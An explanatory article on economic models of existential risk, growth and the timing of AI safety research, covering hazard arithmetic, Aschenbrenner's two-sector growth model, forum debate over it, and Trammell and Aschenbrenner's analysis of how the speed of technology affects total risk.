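# When to do AI safety research: what economic models of growth and existential risk say

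## Hazard, safety knowledge and the order of research

Some technologies could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Capability research makes technology, including AI, more powerful or productive. Safety research lowers the chance that a given level of capability causes catastrophe. In AI, it includes making systems pursue the goals their developers intend, studying how they work internally, and testing them.

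Safety research and capability research draw on the same scarce researchers, money and, in AI, computing power, which raises the question of whether safety research should come before, alongside or after capability research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early answer in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This principle does not specify how much protection is enough before the next advance, or what to do if protective research cannot be done until the dangerous technology exists. Economists have since built formal models of when to do safety research. Their answers differ widely, but nearly all the models account for risk in the same way.

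### Hazard and probability

The accounts start from the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time, and the running total is the cumulative hazard, H. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. H is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

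P = 1 − e^(−H),

or about 11 percent. The answer falls a little short of 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing to destroy in April. The term e^(−H) is the probability of getting through the whole period.

H and P are nearly equal for small risks, but H is noticeably larger than P for large ones. A 75 percent probability corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50 percent, a drop of 25 percentage points. Halving an H of 0.12 lowers the probability from about 11 percent to about 6. The same proportional cut in hazard can therefore reduce the probability by very different amounts, depending on the initial hazard. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can also exceed 1. For example, a rate of 1.2 a month sustained for one month gives a 70 percent probability of catastrophe.

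Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if cumulative hazard, H, is finite over all future time. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year. H then reaches 1 after a thousand years, which means a 63 percent probability of catastrophe, and the probability keeps rising toward certainty. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, H never exceeds 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe over all time stays below 10 percent. A slower decline may not be enough, because H still grows without limit if the hazard rate only halves each time the elapsed time doubles.

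These totals leave out asteroids and other natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, small enough to ignore next to human-caused risk. The period each total covers matters more than this omission. Growth models often add up hazard over the whole future, while Gan adds it up over a few months or years of rapid AI progress and assumes that the danger ends with that period. Their probabilities of catastrophe are therefore not comparable.

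### Risk from staying and risk from advancing

Whether going slower is safer depends on where the hazard comes from. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology. Each month in which many people can engineer a pathogen, or a company runs an AI model able to act against its developers' intentions, brings another chance of disaster. Transition risk, which Bostrom and Gan call step risk, accumulates with each advance to a new level, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

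As a hypothetical example, if society spends ten months at a level with state risk of 0.02 a month and then makes an advance with transition risk of 0.1, the cumulative hazard H is 0.3, which gives a 26 percent probability of catastrophe. At half the speed, society spends twenty months at that level and the transition risk is unchanged, so H rises to 0.5 and the probability to 39 percent. A complete halt differs from a slowdown because it stops transition risk for as long as it lasts, while state risk continues to accumulate.

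The assumption that transition risk does not depend on speed is debatable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider cases in which new technologies are either more or less dangerous when they arrive together than in sequence.

The illustration also leaves out what people might do with the extra time. They could use it to build safety knowledge, the accumulated stock that safety research produces and that lowers later hazard. Gan measures this stock by its effect. If S is the stock, then

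hazard rate = (hazard rate without any safety knowledge) × e^(−S),

so that adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves the hazard rate at a given capability and pace of advance. Knowledge on this definition removes a proportion of whatever hazard comes later. It is worth most when most of the danger still lies ahead, and it does nothing about danger already past. Some of it may also stop working when systems become more capable, which is transfer loss.

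Slower capability research therefore has two opposing effects on risk, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes explicit. It gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability level arrives, but it also gives state risk more time to accrue at each level. Which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on safety productivity (how much knowledge a month or year of safety research adds), not on preferences. Gan stresses that nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard.

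### The planner, and why wealth buys safety

Preferences do come in once safety costs people something they want. Many economic models hand that decision to a planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximise a stated objective. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, and in Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier draft under the same title, the objective has the form

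∫ e^(−ρt) · M(t) · u(c(t)) dt.

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that people get from it, and M(t) = e^(−H) is the probability that humanity still exists at time t. The discount rate ρ is how quickly the planner gives less weight to well-being further in the future. At 2 percent a year, the central value that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from the macroeconomics literature, a year of well-being fifty years from now counts for 37 percent as much as one today, and a year a century from now for 14 percent. The model sets utility to zero forever after a catastrophe, which Aschenbrenner regards as exact for extinction and a fair approximation for most other existential catastrophes.

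Even a planner like this, who gives little weight to the far future, has reason to care about safety, because a catastrophe destroys the next few decades along with everything after them. Not every model weighs the two sides this way. Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to AI customers separately and leaves readers to decide how to trade one off against the other.

The planner will give up more as people grow richer, even if their morals stay the same. A tenth pair of shoes adds less to a life than the first pair did, whereas an extra year of life adds a year of everything the person already enjoys. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) showed that, under standard economic preferences, health spending takes up a larger share of income as people get richer. They argued that the growing share Americans spend on health is a rational response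 to rising income. Aschenbrenner applied the same reasoning to existential risk.

The formula behind it takes a few lines. Let utility be

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

where b is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero, and γ is risk aversion, the speed at which the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. One more unit of consumption is worth u′(c) = c^(−γ). Dividing u by u′ turns the value of a year of life into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year:

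u/(u′c) = b·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ).

With made-up values of γ = 2 and b = 5, the ratio at c = 1 is 5 − 1 = 4, so a year of life is worth four years' consumption. If consumption doubles to c = 2, the ratio rises to 10 − 1 = 9. If only this year's well-being were at stake, people at the lower income would give up about 4 percent of their consumption to cut this year's risk of death by one percentage point. People with twice the consumption would give up about 9 percent of it for the same reduction.

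How the ratio changes with consumption depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1.5, and b is set so that the ratio again starts at 4, doubling consumption raises it to about 6.5. In the borderline case γ = 1, where utility is b + ln c, the same doubling raises it only from 4 to 4.7. If γ is below 1, the ratio levels off and never exceeds 1/(1−γ), so greater wealth eventually stops increasing the share spent on safety.

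Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. They also cite an estimate by Klenow and colleagues that a year of life in the United States was worth roughly five times a year's consumption in 2019. So there is some evidence for a present-day ratio of about 4 or 5, but any estimate of how steeply the ratio will rise for people several times richer than anyone in the data is an extrapolation.

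Government spending on safety also differs from what a planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Shulman and Thornley (2024) consider actual policy on existential risk far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate. If that is right, rising wealth may raise the optimal safety budget without raising actual spending.

The wealth effect matters for timing because it could allow growth to come first and pay for safety later. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say technological development can lower risk indirectly in two ways, through the wealth effect and through the faster arrival of technical solutions.

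### Which research has to come first

Wealth affects how much safety a society wants. The order in which it can get that safety depends on sequencing constraints, which are reasons one kind of research must or should come before the other.

Protection may have to be in place before a technology reaches a given level of capability. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* gives the example of nanotechnology. If destructive machines can copy themselves, a single breach could be terminal, so defences should be ready before many independent groups can attack. Gan derives a similar requirement for AI. If a regulator caps the hazard rate and the next system would exceed the cap without protection, safety knowledge must reach some minimum before that system runs. Changing the order of research does not remove this requirement, and a pause that begins after the hazard rate has exceeded the cap cannot undo the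 violation.

Safety research can also depend on capability research. Researchers could hardly examine the inner workings of a large AI model before anyone had built one. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the view that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan sees this as grounds for optimism but not as an estimate regulators can rely on. If safety researchers' productivity does keep rising with capability, some capability research should come first, and the hard part is deciding how far to advance capability before stopping to study the existing models.

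People discover the harms of some technologies only by using them. Safety measures then have to follow adoption, and it may be sensible to release the technology slowly and watch for harm. This approach is much more limited when the harm is existential. Bostrom lists the futility of trial and error among the distinguishing features of existential risks, because no one would survive to learn from the error. People can learn from use only if smaller accidents happen first and resemble the large one closely enough.

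There may also be no constraint on the order of research. Researchers then pursue both kinds of work in parallel, and the planner decides what share of each year's effort goes to safety. Timing still matters, because safety knowledge gained early has more hazard left to reduce. A planner may therefore front-load safety research, doing a larger share of it early in the period of danger.

The difficult cases are those in which opposite constraints apply at once. An AI developer may need protection before running the next system, but may have to run that system to find the protection.

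### A two-stage example

The following toy example, with invented numbers, compares the hazard when safety research is done earlier or later. Technology passes through two stages, with a cumulative hazard of 0.1 in the first and 1.0 in the second. Society can do only one year of safety research, which halves all later hazard. That year can fall before stage one, when nothing dangerous exists yet, or between the stages. Doing the research between the stages may mean living with stage-one technology for an extra year, which adds 0.1 of state risk in some of the rows below. The last two rows assume that research is more productive once stage-one technology is there to study, so the year cuts later hazard to a quarter of its original level.

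| When the research happens | Effect on later hazard | Added exposure | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | none | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 67% |
| Before stage one | halves it | none | 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 | 42% |
| Between the stages | halves it | none | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 45% |
| Between the stages | halves it | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 50% |
| Between the stages | cuts it to a quarter | none | 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 30% |
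| Between the stages | cuts it to a quarter | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 36% |

When research is equally productive at both dates, doing it first is better because it also protects stage one. When later research is twice as productive (two halvings instead of one), waiting is better, even if it adds exposure. Doing research first gives an H of 0.55. For waiting to give a lower H, research between the stages must cut the second stage's hazard to below 0.45 of its original size, or below 0.35 if waiting adds exposure. Later research would therefore have to produce about 15 percent more safety knowledge than early research in the first case, and about 50 percent more in the second.

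Those thresholds are low because nearly all of the hazard is in stage two. If the same total were split evenly, with 0.55 in each stage, no gain in productivity could make waiting the better choice. Even if later research eliminated the hazard in stage two, the 0.55 from stage one would remain, and that already equals the total hazard under early research.

Transfer loss, by contrast, favors research between the stages. With the original hazards, if half of the safety knowledge from before stage one stops working at stage two, the second stage's hazard falls only to about 0.71, H is 0.76, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. Research between the stages then gives a lower probability, 45 percent, or 50 percent with the added exposure, even if it is no more productive than earlier research.

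## Dividing scientists between consumption and safety (Aschenbrenner)

In the two-stage example, the amount of safety research was fixed and only its timing varied. In a growth model, the planner also chooses the amount and can change it every year as society grows richer. Aschenbrenner built such a model by adapting one by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the work on health spending. Jones's model dealt with technologies that save or end individual lives.

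### Jones's two kinds of ideas

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asked how growth theory changes when new technologies affect survival as well as consumption. Jones (2013), in a draft of *Life and Growth*, starts with a deliberately crude "Russian roulette" model. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion x, but with a small probability π it kills the people who undertook it. To a first approximation, the gamble is worth taking as long as

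x > [π/(1−π)] · u(c)/(u′(c)c).

The last term is the value-of-life ratio derived earlier. If γ is 1 or more, the ratio rises without limit as consumption grows, so a rich enough society stops doing research. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ = 2 and b = 5 as before, and that research would raise consumption by 10 percent but carry a 1 percent chance of death. Research is then worth the risk only while c is below 2.

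The crude model leaves out research that makes people safer. Jones therefore adds a second sector, which produces life-saving goods such as vaccines and airbags. An individual's yearly death rate is δ = q^(−β), where q is the amount of life-saving goods per person and β is their potency: 1 percent more of them lowers the death rate by β percent. Scientists can look for consumption ideas or life-saving ideas, and workers can make either kind of good. If ℓ is the share of workers making consumption goods, the best division satisfies

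(1−ℓ)/ℓ = β · δ · ṽ,

where ṽ is the value of a whole remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The right-hand side contains a race. Growth makes life more valuable relative to consumption, at a rate proportional to γ − 1. Meanwhile life-saving goods reduce the number of deaths left to prevent, at a rate proportional to β. The life-saving sector wins a growing share of workers and scientists if

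γ > 1 + β.

If γ is below that threshold, both shares drift toward consumption, and only exact equality keeps them constant.

Jones puts β at about 0.29, because age-adjusted American death rates fell 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007 while real health spending rose 4.1 percent a year. This probably overstates β, since it attributes the whole decline to health spending. The threshold for γ is then about 1.3, a little below the 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Health's share of American research and development spending rose from roughly 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, as a high γ implies. Jones takes this as a sign that the high-γ case is relevant but not as a test of it, since health research may simply have followed health spending that rose for other reasons.

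### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner keeps the two sectors but changes the danger to an existential catastrophe, which consumption makes more likely through emissions, hazardous biotechnology or powerful AI. The risk also depends on total output. A hundred laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are riskier than one, however many people they serve.

Workers produce goods in each sector according to

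C = A^α · L_C and Q = B^α · L_Q.

C is total consumption output and Q (H in the paper) is total safety output, such as pollution control, laboratory containment and locks on nuclear weapons. L_C and L_Q are the numbers of workers in each sector. A is the stock of consumption technology, B is the stock of safety knowledge, and α sets how much output per worker rises as technology improves.

Scientists add to the two stocks each year by

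dA/dt = R_A^λ · A^φ and dB/dt = R_B^λ · B^φ,

where R_A and R_B are the numbers of scientists in each field. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, doubling the scientists less than doubles the year's discoveries, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Aschenbrenner assumes that φ is below 1, which means that a constant number of scientists achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains. Lasting growth therefore needs ever more scientists, and they come from a population N that grows at a constant rate n. Everyone in N is a scientist or a worker, in one sector or the other.

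The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · Q^(−β),

with δ̄ a constant that sets its general level. One percent more consumption output raises the hazard by ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by β percent. In the paper's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3. Doubling consumption output then raises the hazard by 32 percent and doubling safety output lowers it by 19 percent, so doubling both raises it by 7 percent. Safety is expensive under these numbers: with consumption held constant, halving the hazard takes ten times as much safety output.

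The difference ε − β is the scale effect, and it decides what happens if society never changes the shares of people in each job. Output per person in both sectors then grows in the long run at

g = r·n, where r = αλ/(1−φ).

The number r measures how productive research is once diminishing returns have set in. Total output grows at g + n, so the hazard grows at (ε−β)(g+n). If ε is smaller than β, the hazard shrinks toward zero with no special effort. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit, and a safety budget that stays a constant share of the economy ends in catastrophe.

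### The planner's rule

The planner maximises the discounted objective described earlier and can change the shares. Consider moving a few workers. One percent more consumption labour gives one percent more consumption. In units of a year's consumption, call that gain 1. But it also raises the hazard by ε percent, which costs ε·δ·ṽ in the same units, where ṽ is now the value of humanity's continued existence measured in years of consumption. One percent more safety labour gains β·δ·ṽ. An extra worker is a larger percentage of the smaller sector, so each figure has to be divided by that sector's share of workers. At the best division, the last worker is equally valuable in both places:

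(1 − ε·δ·ṽ)/ℓ = β·δ·ṽ/(1−ℓ),

which rearranges to

(1−ℓ)/ℓ = β·δ·ṽ/(1 − ε·δ·ṽ).

The numerator is the same as in Jones's rule, but the denominator is the value of consumption labour minus the danger it creates. As a result, more people work on safety than under Jones's rule.

When the hazard is small and growth is slow, ṽ is roughly the yearly value-of-life ratio divided by the discount rate. A ratio of 4 and a discount rate of 2 percent give a ṽ of about 200 years of consumption. The table applies the rule to a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, with ε and β as in the simulation. The higher values of ṽ are illustrative.

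| Value of survival, ṽ (years of consumption) | δ·ṽ | Share of workers in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| 800 | 0.8 | 26% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 75% |

When γ is above 1, the safety share rises because growing consumption raises ṽ. The planner moves scientists between consumption and safety by a similar rule, which also depends on δ·ṽ but adds a correction for how quickly each kind of idea gains value.

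The product δ·ṽ cannot rise above 1/ε, here 2.5. At that point the denominator reaches zero, and one more unit of consumption would do as much harm through the hazard as it does good. On the long-run path with ε above β, δ·ṽ approaches this limit and stays there, so the hazard then has to fall at the same rate as the value of survival rises.

### Three long-run outcomes

That last fact is enough to work out whether humanity can survive indefinitely. If γ is above 1, ṽ grows at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person, g_c, so the hazard falls at (γ−1)g_c. The hazard equation gives a second expression for the same change. Once nearly everyone works on safety, the hazard grows at (ε−β)n + ε·g_c − β·g. Setting the two equal gives

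g_c = [β·g − (ε−β)n]/(γ + ε − 1).

Consumption can keep growing while the hazard falls only if the top line is positive. Since g = r·n, that means

(ε−β)/β < r.

The left side measures how quickly a larger economy becomes more dangerous, and r measures how quickly research can respond. Aschenbrenner's results for the planner and for a society with fixed shares are as follows.

| | Fixed shares | Planner, γ ≤ 1 | Planner, γ > 1 |
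|---|---|---|---|
| ε < β | Hazard falls exponentially; lasting survival possible | Same | Same |
| ε > β, but (ε−β)/β < r | Hazard grows without limit; catastrophe certain | Hazard levels off or falls too slowly; catastrophe certain | Hazard falls exponentially; lasting survival possible |
| (ε−β)/β > r | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

In the middle row, the outcome depends on preferences. If γ is below 1, the value-of-life ratio levels off and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to elapsed time, which is too slow for lasting survival.

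In the bottom row, population growth would raise the hazard faster than safety research lowered it, even if society put nearly everyone into safety. Stopping population growth would not help for long, because safety knowledge would stop growing too. Shrinking consumption could contain the hazard, but people would eventually be so poor that, in the model's terms, life was worse than death.

Certain catastrophe here means that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, though not necessarily soon. Aschenbrenner shared the draft in a forum post, leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In the discussion under the post, Benjamin Todd pointed out that a doomed civilisation might still last tens of millions of years, and that extending its life could be very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds with lasting survival matter far more, but agreed that the case needed more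 thought.

It is hard to say which row describes the real world. Aschenbrenner argues that ε is probably larger than β. Over the past century, output and technological risk both seem to have grown enormously, while the share of effort going to safety rose from almost nothing. Under the assumed equation, this requires a positive scale effect. But Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and the level of existential risk is also a matter of judgement. For r, the draft cites a range of 0.5 to 2 from Jones and Romer. Recent evidence of sharply diminishing returns to research supports the low end, where catastrophe is certain once ε exceeds 1.5 times β. At the high end, ε must exceed 3 times β. Unavoidable catastrophe is therefore well within the range of plausible parameters, and the draft calls it "surprisingly possible". Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper keeps the other main claims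 in its abstract but drops the 2019 warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert.

### The simulated path

Aschenbrenner simulates only the hopeful cell of the middle row, reasoning that nothing anyone does could change the chance of lasting survival in the doomed cases. The simulation uses γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent a year. Aschenbrenner chose the remaining parameters so that the year representing today would have a hazard of about 0.1 percent, consumption growth of about 1 percent, around 95 percent of workers in the consumption sector, and a year of life worth four years' consumption.

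On the resulting path, the hazard starts low and rises as the economy grows. It keeps rising for a while after people begin moving into safety work, then peaks and eventually falls exponentially. This is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after the environmental Kuznets curve, the theory that pollution first rises and later falls as countries grow richer. Aschenbrenner connects it to the idea of a "time of perils", in which humanity is rich enough to destroy itself but too poor to want to spend much on preventing that.

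The planner moves workers into safety first, to make more of the safety goods that people already know how to make, and moves scientists only later. So the planner does not front-load safety research, and a rising hazard today is compatible with the planner's optimum. But the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, so this schedule is not the safest one available. Aschenbrenner notes that someone who cared mainly about the distant future would want more safety work now, and that extra work is likely to be especially valuable while so few people do it.

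In the simulation, the probability of surviving indefinitely is 19.3 percent, given survival to the present. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of 1.65, the hazard that would accumulate over 1,650 years at today's assumed rate of 0.1 percent a year. The probability depends heavily on that 0.1 percent target, which Aschenbrenner took from earlier work as a common benchmark. If the whole hazard curve were half as high, the probability would be 44 percent, and if it were twice as high, less than 4 percent.

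The first experiment raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent for thirty years, which leaves the economy permanently larger. The hazard climbs faster at first, and even hundreds of years later an observer would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people become rich sooner, so they shift toward safety sooner, and the hazard starts to fall earlier. The probability of lasting survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. The thirty years of faster growth lower H by about as much as 75 years at today's hazard rate would raise it.

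The gain disappears if the growth does not last. In a second experiment, population grows at 2 percent for forty years and then not at all for forty, returning it to its old path. The boom adds hazard while it lasts and leaves people no richer afterwards, so the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A temporary slump followed by a full recovery slightly raises the chance of survival.

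Lasting stagnation is the worst case. Slower growth keeps society near the peak of the risk curve for longer, and a complete halt keeps the hazard at its current level, so catastrophe eventually occurs. Aschenbrenner concludes that even people who care only about the far future should fear short-term stagnation if it leaves the economy permanently smaller.

Growth is a slow way to raise concern for safety, though. In Aschenbrenner's approximation for a society already fairly well off, doubling everyone's consumption raises the value of survival as much as lowering the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.41 percent if γ = 1.5, to 1 percent if γ = 2, and to only 1.87 percent if γ = 1.1. At the simulated growth rate, consumption takes about seventy years to double. When Todd asked whether direct spending on safety might now do much more good than faster growth, Aschenbrenner replied that this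 could well be true.

### What the order of research leaves out

In Aschenbrenner's model, neither sector's research equation includes the other sector's stock of knowledge. Scientists can therefore develop safety knowledge for technologies nobody has invented, and having an advanced system to study doesn't help them. Early safety research also loses none of its value when applied to later technologies. Because neither kind of research has to come first, the timing of safety research depends on how much consumption the planner must give up for it and how much the planner is willing to give up.

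In Aschenbrenner's model, hazard comes only from the current level of output, so all of it is state risk. A discovery is harmless until workers use it to produce something, and faster discovery adds no danger in itself. In the thread under leopold's post, the commenter riceissa contrasted this with Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it. If the danger comes from discovery itself, faster growth brings the same danger sooner.

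riceissa also proposed a test case: suppose growth stopped for a thousand years. In the model the hazard stays where it is. riceissa expected it to drop to a low level, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Philip Trammell, who supervised the draft, agreed in the same thread that experiments can go wrong and that the model leaves this out. But Trammell guessed that most of the present hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so that ending research might lower it from 1 percent a century to something like 0.8 percent. That is an illustration of a guess. If it is roughly right for today, it could still be wrong for a period in which AI research is the main source of danger. How the speed of technology changes total risk is the subject of the later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

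The model has no separate equation for AI, which appears only as an example of what growing consumption may bring, so the long time scale makes the results hard to apply to AI. If g is set equal to n for illustration, the simulation's other parameters imply that consumption grows 0.22 percent a year in the long run and that the hazard takes more than 600 years to halve. Commenting on leopold's post, riceissa noted that people who worry about AI usually think in terms of the next 20 to 100 years, and that faster growth raises the simulated hazard over the first hundred years. Alex HT, another commenter, replied that different parameters would compress the curve into decades, but conceded that if AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of growth never arrive.

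The two kinds of research may also respond differently to growth. Aschenbrenner gives both sectors the same α, λ and φ because he has no evidence that they differ. riceissa cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. In the model's terms, λ would be higher for capability research than for safety research. More scientists would then advance capability faster than safety, unless the planner moved enough of them to safety research.

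### How much depends on the hazard equation

The division into saved and doomed worlds comes from an assumed equation with two constant exponents, ε and β, but in reality these may change. Societies can switch to safer ways of producing the same things, as when clean power replaces coal, which would lower ε. Future safety technology may be more effective than today's, which would raise β. Either change could move the world from the bottom row of the table to the middle or the top, and we could not predict it from estimates based on the past century. The world could also move down the table if the next technologies are more dangerous per unit of output than the last.

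The doomed case also depends on population growth. Economic growth in this model comes from a growing number of scientists, who also add to the scale that raises the hazard. If productivity could keep rising with a constant population, society could hold consumption per person at a comfortable level while increasing safety output, and the hazard would fall whatever the value of ε. Trammell's suggestions for further work included a growth model that does not rely on population and a separate exponent for population in the hazard equation.

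Some of the argument still holds after these changes. The wealth effect doesn't depend on a particular hazard equation. The model also shows that a time of perils can arise from a few general assumptions, without specifying which technologies arrive when. The claim that faster growth improves the odds of survival requires much stronger assumptions, namely that the hazard responds strongly enough to safety spending and that society does spend on safety.

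### A world without a planner

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, thinks the second of those conditions fails. In a criticism that the user Buck reposted under leopold's post, he argued that treating policy as a worldwide choice between consumption and danger assumes away "approximately all of the problem". A planner who allocated the world's resources would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. The planner would also have prepared for COVID-19 after earlier coronaviruses such as SARS, and would face no competitive pressure to take risks with AI.

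Real decision-makers bear only a small part of the harm. Even the largest country is a small fraction of the world, politicians think about their terms of office, and a single voter or donor is a tiny share of those affected. Shulman objects that states therefore underspend on safety, and that rivalry also leads them to invest in dangerous technology. A state that fears conquest has reason to build risky weapons or risky AI however rich its citizens are. Shulman argues that countries could have both high consumption and very low risk if they solved this problem, and that the level of consumption is not the key variable if they can't.

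Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. The draft grants that protection from existential risk is a global public good, that real spending is unlikely to be optimal, and that the curve does not predict what any particular country will do. It gives two reasons for using a planner anyway. First, over centuries, institutions will probably aim at something like the optimum. Second, even perfect institutions would answer to an impatient public, so the planner's path is the limit of what a democracy would choose. A defender could add that impatience is the larger obstacle, since giving full weight to future generations would raise a country's willingness to pay for safety more than caring about foreigners would. But patience can also intensify rivalry, because a state that cares about the far future has more to gain from controlling it.

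Neither defence restores the case for faster growth. In the draft's fixed-share benchmark, where rising wealth does not move people into safety, extra growth raises the hazard when ε is above β. An arms race would be worse, because some of the new wealth would go towards increasing the danger. Whether growth helps or harms would then depend on how rivals respond to one another, which is the subject of later models of competition between developers.

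## How the speed of technology changes total risk (Trammell and Aschenbrenner)

After the 2019 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model around a simpler question. They take the order in which technologies arrive as given and ask whether moving through it faster makes catastrophe more or less likely. In the December 2024 version, they concluded that a general acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In the December 2025 version, they focused instead on which growth rate minimises risk, and concluded that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade wealth against safety.

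### Time spent at each level

State risk is the simpler case. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. A covers protective technologies as well as dangerous ones, so the hazard rate can rise or fall as A grows. Cumulative hazard adds up over levels of technology as well as over years. Crossing a small step dA at speed dA/dt takes dA ÷ (dA/dt) years, so

H = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (dA/dt)^(−1) dA.

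Each level adds to H its hazard rate times the time society spends there. For example, if society spends twenty years at a level with a hazard rate of 0.3 percent a year, that level adds 0.06 to H. At double the speed, society spends ten years there and the level adds 0.03. Society crosses every level at either speed, so going faster cannot add state risk.

If the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, faster progress raises the hazard rate for a while even as it lowers total risk, so people living through the acceleration may think it increases total risk. In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repeats a catastrophe would presumably be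 inevitable.

The argument works only if H is finite. If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, H is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make H finite. For example, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to A, H is infinite when A grows by the same amount every year but finite when A grows by the same percentage every year. Permanent stagnation makes H infinite, because it holds the hazard rate at a positive level forever.

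A boost that later reverses, like the temporary population boom in the 2019 draft, does not get society past any level sooner, so it adds risk whenever the higher level is more dangerous.

### Danger from the advance itself

The calculation changes if developing a technology is itself dangerous. In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They let this transition risk depend on speed:

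hazard rate = f(A) · (dA/dt)^ζ,

where f(A) is how dangerous the discoveries at level A are and ζ is how strongly the danger responds to speed. Adding up over levels as before gives

H = ∫ f(A) · (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA.

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect total risk, because moving twice as fast doubles the hazard rate but halves the time. Each discovery then carries a fixed chance of disaster whenever it happens, as Jones's Russian roulette model assumes. If ζ is below 1, discoveries are safer when they come close together, so acceleration lowers total risk. If ζ is above 1, they are more dangerous close together, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before the next, so acceleration raises total risk.

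Stopping technological progress altogether always minimises transition risk, because later discoveries never happen. The 2025 version combines transition risk with state risk. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the risk-minimising growth rate can be finite if the transition hazard rises more than in proportion to speed. But that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

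### The safest speed

To illustrate with invented numbers, if society has to advance through a fixed range of technology levels, and technology grows x percent a year, the transition takes 50/x years. State risk is 0.4 percent a year throughout, so it contributes 0.2/x to cumulative hazard. The transition hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year at 1 percent growth and rises with the square of the growth rate (ζ = 2), so it contributes 0.05x.

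| Growth per year | Years to cross | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 35% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2% | 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 4% | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 8% | 6.25 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 35% |

Total risk is lowest when growth is 2 percent. A society growing at 1 percent could become both richer and safer by speeding up to 2 percent, but growing faster than that would increase risk. If state risk were a hundred times smaller, the safest growth rate would be 0.2 percent, so very slow growth would still be safer than none.

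A society that instead stopped for good at the start of the range would avoid all the transition risk, but its state risk would add up to 0.2 after 50 years and keep growing. That 0.2 equals the total risk of crossing the whole range at the safest speed. So the case against stopping depends on how far ahead one looks and on how safe the technology at the far end of the range is.

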